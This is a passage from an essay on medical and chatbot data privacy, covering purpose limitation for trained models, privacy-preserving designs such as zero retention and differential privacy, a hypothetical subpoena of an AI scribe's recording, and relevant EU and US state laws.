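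A model is a bad source for police, though. It can't reliably produce a particular patient's record, and a memorized diagnosis would be hard to tell from an invented one. Chat logs would be more useful to them. The more serious risk is that someone reuses the model itself.

### Purpose limitation for models

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect depression from recordings of its patients' voices, after removing their names. It then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on people who phone for a quote. The patients' data never leave the hospital. If the model counts as anonymous, the GDPR's purpose limitation does not apply to the sale, even though the insurer now uses a model built for treatment to help it refuse people cover.

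In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that anyone who trains a model should have to state its purpose, and that nobody should be allowed to use it for another. The limit would still apply when the model changes hands. They also want it to cover anonymised training datasets, which the GDPR leaves free for reuse. They are concerned not only about the patients who supplied the data but also about the people the model harms, who usually have no connection to the hospital.

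The proposal suits a narrow medical model better than a general one like ChatGPT, which has no single purpose. Model weights are also easy to copy, so a regulator might never learn of a forbidden use. A strict rule could stop doctors from adapting a pneumonia detector to find tuberculosis, unless it allowed compatible purposes as the GDPR does. If it also kept the GDPR's exceptions for crime and national security, it would restrain the insurer but not the state. A hospital could still write a purpose limit into its contracts now, and it would at least have to decide in advance whether a police force could be a customer.

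Under the European Health Data Space, companies will soon be able to train algorithms on patients' data. The regulation's limits on harmful uses will protect patients much less if a trained model counts as an anonymous result that its owner can then use for anything.

### Designs that keep less

Engineers can prevent some of these problems by changing where the data go. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) describes an "architectural turn" in chatbot privacy and cites a WhatsApp mode that Meta launched in May 2026. Four designs protect a conversation while software processes or stores it, and two protect records used for training.

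- Processing on the device: the model runs on a phone or a hospital's own computer, so the vendor receives nothing. Police can still seize the device or persuade its owner to unlock it, and a model small enough for a phone is less capable.
- Zero retention: the vendor's server answers and keeps no copy. The privacy company Proton shows how well this can work. It has received 458 binding orders about users of its VPN, which hides their internet addresses, and disclosed nothing because it had no logs, according to CyberInsider's *Proton says it rejected all 47 data requests targeting VPN users*. OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero retention to selected business customers but not to consumers. Customers can rarely check that the vendor keeps its word, and a court could order it to start storing data.
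- Hospital-held keys: the vendor stores recordings that only the hospital can decrypt. The hospital becomes the key holder, whom police can persuade as they persuaded the health department in Mainz. The vendor also has to see the unencrypted speech while its model drafts the note.
- Confidential computing: the processor keeps a running program in encrypted memory that the server's operator should not be able to read, and sends the user's device signed proof of which software is running. This closes the gap that hospital-held keys leave. But in October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. It requires physical access, which the operator has.
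- Federated learning: each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the changes in the weights to a coordinator, which averages them. No records move, but an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the changes, and the finished model can still memorise.
- Differential privacy: the training process limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise to hide what is left.

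Differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record, *M* the training process and *S* any set of possible results. Then

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ,

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the model about whether a particular record was in the data. Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has an ε of 2, so including one record can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. A "record" here is a passage of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If a patient's history filled five passages, ε for the whole history would be 10 and the factor about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. Privacy also cost accuracy. Google compared VaultGemma's abilities with those of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

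Federated learning and differential privacy do not affect chat logs or recordings. A hospital could train its AI scribe with both and still hold a year of audio that police could request.

### One subpoena under three designs

On 20 March a patient tells her doctor at an American hospital that she takes Adderall, a prescription stimulant, and buys it from a colleague named Dan. An AI scribe records the appointment. On 10 June a DEA agent investigating Dan serves an administrative subpoena for the recording.

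| Design | What the vendor has | What the hospital has |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor keeps audio for 90 days | The whole conversation, including Dan's name | The doctor's note, and access to the audio |
| The hospital keeps only the note | Nothing, if it deleted the audio when the doctor signed | "Takes non-prescribed stimulant, advised of risks" |
| Nothing leaves the doctor's tablet | Nothing | Whatever the tablet has not erased, and any note the doctor typed separately |

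Under the first design, the agent gets everything, and HIPAA allows the hospital to comply without telling the patient. If the request had come eight days later, the audio would already have been deleted. Under the second design, the agent learns that the patient takes the drug but not who supplies it. The agent could still summon the doctor to testify, since federal courts recognise no general privilege for what patients tell doctors, but the doctor may not remember a supplier's name mentioned in March.

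Under the third design, no one has to trust the vendor to delete the audio, including any backup or sample kept for quality checks. But the tablet belongs to the hospital, and if the tablet never erases the audio, the agent gets as much as under the first design. If the patient had made the recording on her own phone, the agent would have needed her consent or a warrant, and she would have known about the request.

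Keeping only the note can also harm the patient. If the scribe wrote that she "sells" stimulants instead of "takes" them and the doctor missed the mistake, there would be no recording to prove it. A sensible compromise is to keep the recording for a few days so the patient can check the note against it, and then delete the recording.

### What the EU AI Act and American state laws add

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by their intended purpose. Anyone who changes an existing system's purpose so that it becomes "high-risk", a category that includes many medical and policing uses, takes on the maker's legal duties. This is a weak version of what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want, because it makes repurposing more burdensome without forbidding it. The Act bans police from predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality. It does not limit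 which health records police may obtain, and most of its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. One of those duties could create new evidence, because organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

In the United States, Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers many companies that HIPAA does not. These companies need consent to collect health data beyond what their service requires, and must delete the data on request. The Act's definition of health data includes facts an algorithm infers from other information, so the retailer's pregnancy flag would count. Residents can sue under the Act. Nevada has a similar law that doesn't give residents the right to sue, and OpenAI's health notice refers to both laws.

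Washington's Act lets companies disclose data to help investigate crimes under Washington or federal law, but not crimes under other states' laws. A company there would therefore have grounds to resist an informal request from Texas police about an abortion. Like the state shield laws, the Act would probably not block a federal agency's subpoena.

In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy and required therapists to get a client's written consent before using AI on a recorded session. The consent requirement informs clients about the recording but does not stop police from requesting it. None of these laws gives chatbot users the protection that Part 2 gives patients. If someone tells ChatGPT, rather than a methadone clinic, that they have started using heroin again, their privacy depends on OpenAI's policy and on how courts interpret the Fourth Amendment and the Electronic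 Communications Privacy Act of 1986.
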